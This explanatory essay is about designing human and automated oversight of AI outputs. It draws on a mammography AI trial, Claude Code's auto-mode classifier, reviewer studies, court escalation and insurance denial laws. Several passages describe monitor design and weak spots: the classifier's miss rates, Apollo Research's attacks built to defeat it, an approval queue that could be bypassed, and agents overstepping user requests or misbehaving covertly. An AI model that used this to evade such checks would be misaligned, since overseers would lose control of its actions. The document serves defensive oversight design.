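In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether one reader would be enough for most scans. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 or that the software failed to score.

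The software gave 7.2% of scans the top score, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Radiologists did 44.2% less reading under the new procedure and found more cancers. But those figures could not show how many cancers the single readers had missed. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final results:

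| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

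The trial's main aim was to show that the rate of interval cancers would be no more than 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met that aim. The journal's press release, which appears in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presents the 12% as a reduction that AI achieved, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance.

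In the trial, radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms in that time. Finding them early may save lives, or may lead to treatment that some women never needed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis. The trial is still good evidence that radiologists could do far less reading without missing many more cancers. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

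### How much did the sorting contribute?

Besides sorting the scans, the AI marked suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists read these scans without the marks first, then switched them on. They could see the risk score throughout. Hernström and colleagues intended the visible score to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists more suspicious of high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. The trial measured the combined effect of the tiers, scores and marks, so it doesn't show what the tiers would have achieved alone.

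Other screening studies suggest that the AI's help with reading scans matters. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a Korean study in which a single radiologist normally read each scan. Detection rose by 13.8% when radiologists had AI support, although the number of readers stayed the same. In another trial, AI replaced one of the two radiologists for every scan, and detection was no worse. The review advises against averaging these results with MASAI's because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

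Results from routine screening look similar. In Denmark, reading work fell by 33.5% while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

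The trial supports letting a team that oversees AI drop the second check on low-risk items, but not leave those items unread, because a radiologist looked at every scan. The retailer's plan to leave most replies unread needs a different justification, such as that a wrong reply does little harm.

The scores also measured only the probability of cancer, which was reasonable because missing a cancer is about equally serious whatever the scan's score. Losses from AI errors vary far more. If the retailer with 600 minutes of review a day ranked its work by probability of error alone, it would spend all its time on refunds, which go wrong most often, and avoid $2,800 of expected loss a day instead of $25,400.

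The radiologists were also unusually well placed to disagree with the software. Nearly all had more than five years' experience of reading screening scans, and they learned what happened to the women they called back. The trial's instructions were to call back any woman whose scan was in the highest-scoring group, about 1% of the total, unless the AI had made an obvious mistake, but the radiologists called back only 38.9% of these women. People who approve an agent's actions while doing other work may be much less willing to object.

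### Approving one command at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it acts. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when Claude presents a plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

These figures do not prove that users review plans more carefully than commands. Most commands are safe, so approving 97% of them could be correct. Users may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different design. A better test would include a command that everyone agrees is dangerous and count how many users stop it.

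Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed. The same commands also went through auto mode, in which a classifier, an AI model that sorts safe actions from dangerous ones, decides in place of the user. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

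| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Adding a person after the software would have achieved almost nothing here. The software missed 116 commands, and testers caught only six of those, which would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught about 16. A team that combines software with human review therefore needs to know how often people catch the errors that the software misses, because their detection rate on all errors may be a poor guide.

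The testers also got worse during a session. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had only simulated such a decline, using a model in which a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start, so fewer requests might have prevented the decline but would not have made them good reviewers.

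### Would real users do better?

The testers worked in an environment that the researchers had set up, so they had no files of their own to lose. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, though not what it measured, and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. Real users may be more careful with a database they depend on, or they may approve requests even faster when nobody is evaluating them.

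Anthropic was also judging its own product, and it has a commercial reason to want Claude to work longer without interruption. A high detection rate alone does not show that a check is good, because software that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

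Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Flagged sessions are also not a random sample of all sessions.

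Auto mode's miss rate depends on the test. It missed 11% of the commands in the tester study and 7% of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, designed to defeat it. Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17% when it introduced auto mode, based on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. A sample that small is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

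Despite the tester study, Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. This advice could be right, because someone who spends half an hour on one database change may catch far more than someone who clicks through 50 requests while trying to finish another task. But the study didn't measure such careful review, so a team that follows the advice should test how well its own reviewers do.

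### Tiers based on possible damage

MASAI sorted scans by how likely they were to show cancer. Claude Code's auto mode instead starts with what an action could do, and assigns it to one of three tiers:

- **Actions that change nothing**, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance.
- **Edits inside the project folder** also go ahead, because version control, which records every change to the code, lets people review them later.
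- **Everything else**, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier.

The classifier uses more than twenty rules to decide what to block. Many cover actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting stored data in bulk or overwriting a project's history. Others cover actions that affect more than the user's own work. By default, only the project the user is working on is trusted, so the classifier treats sending the project's code to an unfamiliar website as a possible leak. The user can add other trusted destinations.

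The classifier receives the user's request and the agent's attempted action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent has little opportunity to argue for a lower tier. It also classifies an action by its effect, so putting a dangerous command inside a harmless-looking script should not lower the action's tier.

Users had often weakened the tiers themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for permission, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. Unlike Utah's plaintiffs, who sought a higher tier, these users moved dangerous actions into a tier with no review. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules so that the commands they cover still go through the classifier.

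A classifier that sorts actions by consequence must also determine whether the user wanted them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as permitted by the user. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The retailer could reduce such mistakes by requiring a manager to name the exact records before its agent deletes any.

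### Why people approve too much

Approval prompts often leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. Some users therefore approved actions without enough information to judge them, although incident reports cannot show how often human review prevents harm.

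The reviewer may also have conflicting goals. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone using an agent has to pursue their own task while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. Every refusal delays the work they want done. A manager at the retailer who is waiting for a database change should therefore not be its only reviewer.

Experts are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at all levels of experience became much less accurate. Sánchez also cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had been trained to use AI.

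Relying on AI may also weaken people's skills. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine in their work and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else may have caused the drop, and Sánchez treats the result as an early warning. If the same happens in AI oversight, the retailer's reviewers could become worse at judging refunds as the agent handles more of them.

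Warning people about automation bias is therefore unlikely to be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise Article 14 for requiring AI providers to help overseers stay aware of the bias. They argue that the bias also comes from the system's design and the conditions in which people use it, and the organisation using the AI controls many of those conditions.

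People do not always perform as badly as Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Based on the published figures, people who approved each action individually blocked roughly 60% of those seven, and an automated reviewer blocked about 54%.

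The difference from Anthropic's result may come from the tasks, the software, how easy the bad actions were to recognise, or how often they occurred. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were out of bounds, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones, which is closer to normal work. A test with many errors could therefore make reviewers look much better than they are in practice.

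### Which remedies help?

Sending people fewer approval requests does not necessarily improve their decisions. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far.

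The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the difficult decisions. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. A tier based on consequences is of little use if it only produces another prompt that people approve. For some actions, such as deleting customer records without a backup, the retailer should choose "never".

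Giving reviewers better information is more promising. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where an action looks harmless until someone considers the earlier steps. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, so a prompt that shows only the next action gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

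Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
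| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last version added a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the supporting log entries. These additions may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the adjusted difference from the full log ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Half the proposed actions were unsafe, so the volunteers were probably more alert than people doing ordinary work.

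In user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, grouping an agent's steps into summaries left less to read but could hide errors. Hossain and colleagues tried to avoid this with a new prompt that made each statement easy to check. But when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with this prompt, the same number as with the full log.

The better prompt takes about twice as long to answer as the short one, so in 1,000 seconds a reviewer could answer about 61 short prompts or 30 of the better ones. If one action in ten is unsafe, the reviewer would stop 2.8 unsafe actions with the short prompts and 2.3 with the better ones. This advantage for short prompts assumes that every action carries the same stakes and that the reviewer never tires. It disappears when a few actions carry most of the risk, because the reviewer has time to examine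 all of those properly.

Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) wanted some checkpoints during a task instead of a single one at the end, but one said they would rather do the work themselves than check every step. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 people also preferred checkpoints within a task. These preferences do not show that people catch more errors with checkpoints during a task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison in which the choice of oversight strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

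The largest improvement in the work by Hossain and colleagues came from a software monitor, which traced the origin of each file's contents and detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that occurred fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. If the retailer can state a rule precisely, such as never sending customers' addresses outside the company, it should enforce the rule in software before asking people to watch for violations.

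### Designing tiers around what reviewers can do

A person can often settle many small actions with one larger decision. The retailer's reviewer could check how the agent interprets a new returns policy before it decides 150 refunds, or approve a complete database migration plan after seeing the results of a trial run on a copy. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people engage more with this kind of decision, although nobody has shown that they find more dangers in plans.

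An agent may not follow the plan a reviewer approved, so the retailer's software should compare each later action with that plan and stop the agent if, for example, it tries to change a different database table. The reviewer should also be able to do more than approve or reject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that lets developers ask for simple confirmation or hand control to a person who can change the details before the action runs.

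The team should set tiers by possible damage first and risk score second. Any action that is irreversible or affects many customers belongs in the top tier, even if the agent rarely gets it wrong. Where stakes within a tier are similar, the team can rank items by probability of error, as MASAI did with mammograms. The retailer's closest equivalent is refunds of roughly the same size.

This approach also matches what many users already think. In interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, Salerno and colleagues found that people were most comfortable granting limited, low-risk access and drew firmer boundaries around sensitive data and destructive actions. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because fatigue can produce the same pattern. If a reviewer approves 50 database changes in a row, the software should not require less review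 of the next one on that basis.

The team should then measure how well its reviewers perform instead of assuming it. The retailer with 20 database changes a day assumes its reviewers catch 60% of the bad ones, which would leave $16,000 of its $40,000 expected daily loss. If they caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, $34,560 would remain. Database changes would still rank first, so the team could not detect the problem from the ranking.

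Suppose the retailer adds an automated check that catches 89% of bad changes, leaving an expected loss of $4,400 a day. If reviewers then catch 60% of what the software misses, their 300 minutes of work avoid another $2,640 in losses, far more than their $200 in wages. If they catch only 5%, as the testers did, they avoid about $230, and the retailer might do better to spend the money on tested backups. These rates come from a different task, but the example shows how much the decision depends on the share of missed errors that reviewers catch, which few teams have measured.

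When the team plants bad changes to measure this number, it should use changes that the automated check has already allowed, since those are what reviewers need to catch. It should spread them across the day to see whether reviewers' performance declines, and keep them rare so that the test resembles normal work. A precise measurement will take time, because even after 40 planted changes, a measured detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

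The planted changes might also keep reviewers alert. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had become less careful until an AI cited a nonexistent article, which they said "snapped me out of it". But if reviewers do well only because they expect a test, their performance may fall when the tests stop, so the team would need to keep planting changes for as long as it relies on the result.

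Such tests are expensive, so a small team may prefer a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist can confirm that reviewers have had training and can stop the system, but not that they notice errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and testing reviewers when its results are unclear. For the retailer's top tier, where one missed error could cost $200,000, testing the reviewers from the start would be safer.

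## When should an item be passed to a person, or to a more senior one?

Tiers settle how much review most outputs get, but some items need more than their tier allows. At the retailer, the software may fail to match a refund to an order, or a reviewer may open a refund and suspect a fraud that only a manager can settle. Three kinds of event can trigger this escalation:

- **A score crosses a threshold.** The software rates a refund as 12% likely to be wrong, and anything above 5% goes to a person.
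- **A rule names the type of case.** Every refusal of a refund above $500 goes to a person, whatever its score.
- **Someone affected objects.** A customer disputes a refusal, and a person looks at it again.

### How courts pass a dispute upward

In US federal courts, a discovery ruling usually goes to a more senior judge only if a party objects. Magistrate judges, whom the district judges select, make the first ruling in many discovery disputes. *Discovery Dark Matter*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, cites a survey in which about 80% of district judges regularly referred discovery matters to magistrate judges. The losing party can ask the district judge to reconsider. The district judge may overturn the ruling only if it is "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", and so must let a reasonable ruling stand even if he or she would have decided differently.

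Higher courts rarely review a district court's discovery rulings. A party usually has to wait for the final judgment before it can appeal, and at least 90% of civil cases settle. If a case does reach an appeal court, that court will reverse a discovery ruling only if the lower court abused its discretion and the mistake did real harm. The Supreme Court heard six discovery cases in fifteen years. According to the article, this is deliberate. Trial judges handle such disputes every day and know the case, so appeal judges save their time for questions of law.

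The second look does correct some mistakes. The article draws on almost 1,000 decisions in which district judges reviewed the work of magistrate judges. In one, the magistrate judge had limited discovery before the plaintiff could respond. In another, the magistrate judge had ordered a party to hand over a page of its lawyers' work, although other documents contained the same information. A second judge can spot mistakes like these from the file.

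But the article gives no overall reversal rate, and it concedes that the number of wrong discovery rulings is hard to estimate. Judges settle many disputes informally, and few losing parties appeal. Judges also have little reason to spend long on a ruling that nobody is likely to overturn.

Review by a district judge also does not make judges consistent with one another. Federal judges in northern Illinois once took three different approaches to whether a lawyer who accidentally disclosed confidential advice could still keep it out of the case. A district judge's correction does not bind the other judges, and the lenient standard of review can leave a question unsettled for years. One district judge rejected an objection on the ground that the order could not be "contrary to law" when the appeals court had not yet addressed the issue.

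A ruling's label can also hide its stakes. In one insurance case, the policy covered wind damage but not flood damage, and a magistrate judge barred the plaintiff's expert from testifying about which had caused her losses. The plaintiff could not win without that testimony, but the district judge still classed the order as one that did not decide the case, so the lenient standard of review applied.

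The retailer could copy the two levels but vary the standard of review. For a disputed refund, the senior reviewer can check only whether the first decision was clearly wrong, which is quick. For a bulk deletion, the senior reviewer should decide the matter from scratch. If two reviewers keep answering the same question differently, someone should write a rule that binds both.

### When a score crosses a threshold

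The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages. Anthropic instructs the first to answer only yes or no and to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the model looks at the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. The second stage can release an action but cannot block one that the first stage allowed, so it removes false alarms and adds misses:

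| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data-theft attempts allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If 1,000 of every million actions are dangerous, the first stage alone would block about 84,900 harmless actions and miss 66 dangerous ones. Both stages together would block about 4,000 harmless actions and miss about 170 dangerous ones. Adding the second stage therefore avoids about 80,900 false alarms but causes 104 more misses, so it is worthwhile only if one miss does less harm than about 780 false alarms.

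A false alarm in auto mode usually wastes little time, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another way. If that takes ten seconds, 780 false alarms take about two hours, compared with 13 hours if a person has to spend a minute on each. The second stage is worth having when a miss means an hour spent restoring a file, but not for the production database, where one destructive change could mean 2,000 lost hours. There, the retailer should let the first stage's block stand.

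Having a person decide on each of those blocks could make things worse. The first stage catches 934 of the 1,000 dangerous actions, and the second still blocks 830 of them. To match the second stage, a person would need to stop 89% of the dangerous actions in a queue where only one item in 92 is dangerous. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6%. After both stages, about one blocked action in six is dangerous, so a reviewer has a much better reason to pay attention.

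The figure of 780 is rough. It rests on about five extra misses among the 52 real dangerous actions in Anthropic's test, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 400 to 2,500. On the 1,000 artificial attempts, the second stage added proportionally fewer misses, and the same calculation gives about 2,100. The figure also depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 10,000 actions in a million were dangerous, the second stage would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than 77 times as bad as a false alarm. An independent test on ambiguous requests found more misses than Anthropic did.

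The threshold should therefore move with the stakes. By the earlier comparison of benefit per minute with the price of a minute, an item should go to a person when

probability of error > (minutes × price of a minute) ÷ (loss × chance of catching the error).

For the retailer with 600 minutes of review a day, where a minute is worth $4.67, this gives very different thresholds:

| Item | Minutes | Loss from an error | Chance of catching it | Pass to a person above |
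|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reply | 1 | $20 | 0.8 | 29% |
| Ordinary refund | 3 | $400 | 0.7 | 5% |
| Bulk refund | 10 | $5,000 | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| Database change | 15 | $200,000 | 0.6 | 0.06% |

If the retailer used a 5% threshold for everything, a typical database change would never reach a person, because only 1% of these changes are bad. The thresholds also depend on the scores being accurate. About one in 20 of the refunds that score 5% should turn out to be wrong, and the team can check this against its random reserve.

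### When blocks pile up

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode also stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the process instead.

If false alarms were independent, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million tries. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest that the agent keeps attempting something similar or that the classifier is misjudging the task, and a person can resolve either problem. The limit of 20 blocks works only because the second stage removes most false alarms. With the first stage alone, an agent would reach the limit after about 235 harmless actions.

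The fallback counts only blocked actions, so an agent whose dangerous actions all get through will never trigger it. The retailer would still need to review a sample of the actions that the classifier allows.

Whatever triggers a flag, the person who receives it must be able to act on it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that each flag have a named owner who can reject the work, narrow it or let it continue. The flag should also list the evidence, what is on hold and what will restart it. The retailer should pause only the doubtful refund and any action that depends on it, because a refusal may come too late if the agent carries on before the owner decides, and stopping everything would hold up all the other refunds.

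An approval queue may also be easier to bypass than it looks. Jarmak built one for agents' decisions, and an audit found that some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, so an action could go ahead without approval. The retailer can test its own queue by rejecting a harmless trial action and checking that the action does not happen.

Some evidence suggests that sending people only selected cases works better than asking them to watch everything. Jarmak describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which this selective escalation improved detection by about 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The agents in that experiment were misbehaving covertly, so the gain may differ in ordinary work.

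### Letting a model defer when it is unsure

A model can also select which cases to pass to a person. In selective prediction, it acts only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and hands over the rest. The team tests the threshold on past cases with known answers. If the model makes no mistakes on 600 refunds above the threshold, then by the rule of three its error rate on such refunds is below 0.5%, with 95% confidence. The team must choose the threshold before the test, because the best of 20 thresholds tried on the same cases may have done well by luck.

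Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee. Suppose the retailer has 999 past refunds with known answers, and the model gives a probability to "approve" and to "refuse" for each. The team finds the 50th lowest probability that the model gave to a correct answer, say 30%. For a new refund, the software keeps every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 90% to "approve", the software keeps only that answer and acts on it. If the model gives 60% to "approve" and 40% to "refuse", the software keeps both and a person decides.

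This method keeps the correct answer at least 95% of the time, even with a poor model, though a poor model passes more refunds to people. If the new refund comes from the same mix as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of falling among the lowest 50.

The 5% is an average over all refunds, including those that people decide. If the model passes a fifth of them to people, up to 6.25% of its own decisions could be wrong. The error rate could also be much higher for a small group, such as customers who write in Spanish. And the guarantee no longer holds when the returns policy changes, because new refunds differ from the old ones.

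Both methods consider only the model's uncertainty, but a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the reviewer. In learning to defer, the software also estimates how likely the reviewer is to be right. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being right about a refund where an error costs $400, so the expected loss is $80. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would reduce the expected loss to $40 and use $14 of time, for a total of $54, so the refund should go to the reviewer. If the reviewer is right only 82% of the time, the total is $86 and the model should decide. To use this method, the team needs records of how reviewers perform on the same kinds of case.

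No deferral method helps with a mistake the model makes confidently. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions so that it would stop treating vague requests as permission, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A fixed rule that requires the user to confirm certain actions applies however confident the model is.

### When a rule names the case

US health insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, which is called prior authorization. Several laws let software approve these requests but require a clinician to make any denial. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, explains that a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal health program for older and disabled people.

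Seven states passed their own laws on the subject in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Since July, insurers in Iowa may use AI for the initial review but not as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request. Georgia's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a licensed health care provider to review and approve each denial.

KLRD's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), from the Kansas legislature's research staff, counts Arizona among four states that acted in 2025. The AMA, a doctors' organisation, notes that early drafts of Arizona's law focused on AI. The final version instead requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgment, so an insurer cannot escape the rule by arguing that its software is not AI.

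Treating approvals and denials differently makes sense because different people bear the loss. An insurer that wrongly approves a treatment loses its own money, so it has good reason to improve its software. A wrong denial harms the patient and may save the insurer money. Social Security's reviews of approvals, by contrast, protect public money.

The rule also saves a lot of work. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. If software approved all the others, clinicians would see about one request in 13. If they spent ten minutes on each denial, the whole program would need roughly 340 full-time clinicians to review them.

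A rule like this applies only to the cases it names. Most of the state laws cover decisions about medical necessity, but KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) found that medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denying in-network claims on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Administrative reasons made up 25% and "other" 36%. An insurer that wanted to avoid the clinician's review would also have a reason to label a denial administrative.

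The state laws generally do not apply to employers that fund their own health plans, and those plans cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome, although the proposal would leave some consumer protections in place.

A law that requires a clinician to make a decision cannot easily ensure that the clinician pays attention. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without assessing them individually. The settlement compensated patients. A regulator could ask insurers how often clinicians reject the denials that software proposes. If a clinician has accepted 1,000 in a row, either the software is extremely accurate or the clinician is not really reviewing them.

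The retailer could adopt the same rule and let its agent approve refunds but not refuse them. If the agent proposes to refuse 20 of its 150 refunds a day, a person spending four minutes on each proposed refusal would need 80 minutes, instead of the 600 needed to review all 150 refunds. The rule should cover every outcome that leaves the customer without the money, including a request for more documents that nobody follows up. Otherwise the agent could delay a refund indefinitely without refusing it.

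### Can a team rely on complaints?

Health insurance is a good test of whether objections bring errors to light, because patients have a lot to lose and a legal right to appeal. The most recent results come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which covers large insurers in 2025. Those insurers did not have to publish how many denials people appealed, so the latest appeal rates are from 2024:

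| Type of denial | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2025 | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorization, 2025 | Not published | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, prior authorization, 2025 | Not published | 43% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% |

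The two Medicare Advantage success rates are not directly comparable, because the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers. Some Medicare Advantage appeals, like some Social Security appeals, may have succeeded because of new evidence. But the second review often changed the result, so an objection is a good reason to review a decision again.

Appeals are much less useful for finding all the errors. In Medicare Advantage, successful appeals reversed about 9% of all denials in 2024, and nobody appealed 88.5%. If all the unappealed denials were right, only that 9% were wrong. If they were all wrong, the figure would be 98%. The share of wrong denials that appeals corrected depends on the error rate among cases that nobody contested, counting every reversal as an error:

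| Unappealed denials that were wrong | Share of all wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 40% | 21% |

Even on the most favorable of these assumptions, appeals left about half the errors in place.

How often people appeal is also a poor guide to where the errors are. KFF reports that in traditional Medicare, the government-run program, patients and providers appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment and supplies, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9%. A manager who went by the rate of appeals would investigate ambulances first and might never look at equipment. The few people who appealed over equipment may have had unusually strong cases, but the only way to find out is to review a sample of the denials that weren't appealed.

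Many people don't object because they give up or don't know that they can. *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?* (Shryock, 2026) reports a survey in which most patients who faced a delay or denial abandoned the care, although nearly half of those who appealed won. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert. A low number of requests is therefore weak evidence that the process is working well, as Utah's courts found when lawyers rarely asked for extra discovery.

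In Medicare Advantage, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer rejects an appeal, which reduces the dependence on persistence. Medicaid managed care and HealthCare.gov plans have no automatic outside medical review. According to KFF, federal inspectors have suggested that the prospect of outside review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to examine appeals more closely, which could help explain why appeals there succeed more often. The programs differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show how much the automatic step contributes.

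The retailer can make objecting easier by explaining each refusal and letting customers contest it with one click. If a reviewer upholds a refusal, the software could send it to a second reviewer without waiting for the customer to complain again. Customers who receive too much money will still say nothing, so complaints can reveal only errors that go against the customer.

The team should also check a random sample of the refusals that nobody contests. If 20% of those are wrong, a sample of 250 would put the rate between about 15% and 25%. The team could then work out what share of wrong refusals it learns about from customers' complaints.

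## Where does the comparison between courts and AI oversight fail?

A judge deciding how much fact-finding a case deserves has advantages that a reviewer of AI outputs usually lacks. Two opposing parties supply the information, the amount claimed indicates the stakes, and a mistake in one case rarely recurs in thousands of others. Lawsuits also take time and money to bring, which limits how many a court receives.

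### The case for borrowing from law

Researchers in a new field called legal alignment want developers to draw on law when they design AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues that law in a democracy has a public legitimacy that company-written principles lack. Judges also use established methods, including balancing tests and proportionality, to decide between conflicting values. By contrast, the principles that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 gave little guidance on what to do when their values conflicted.

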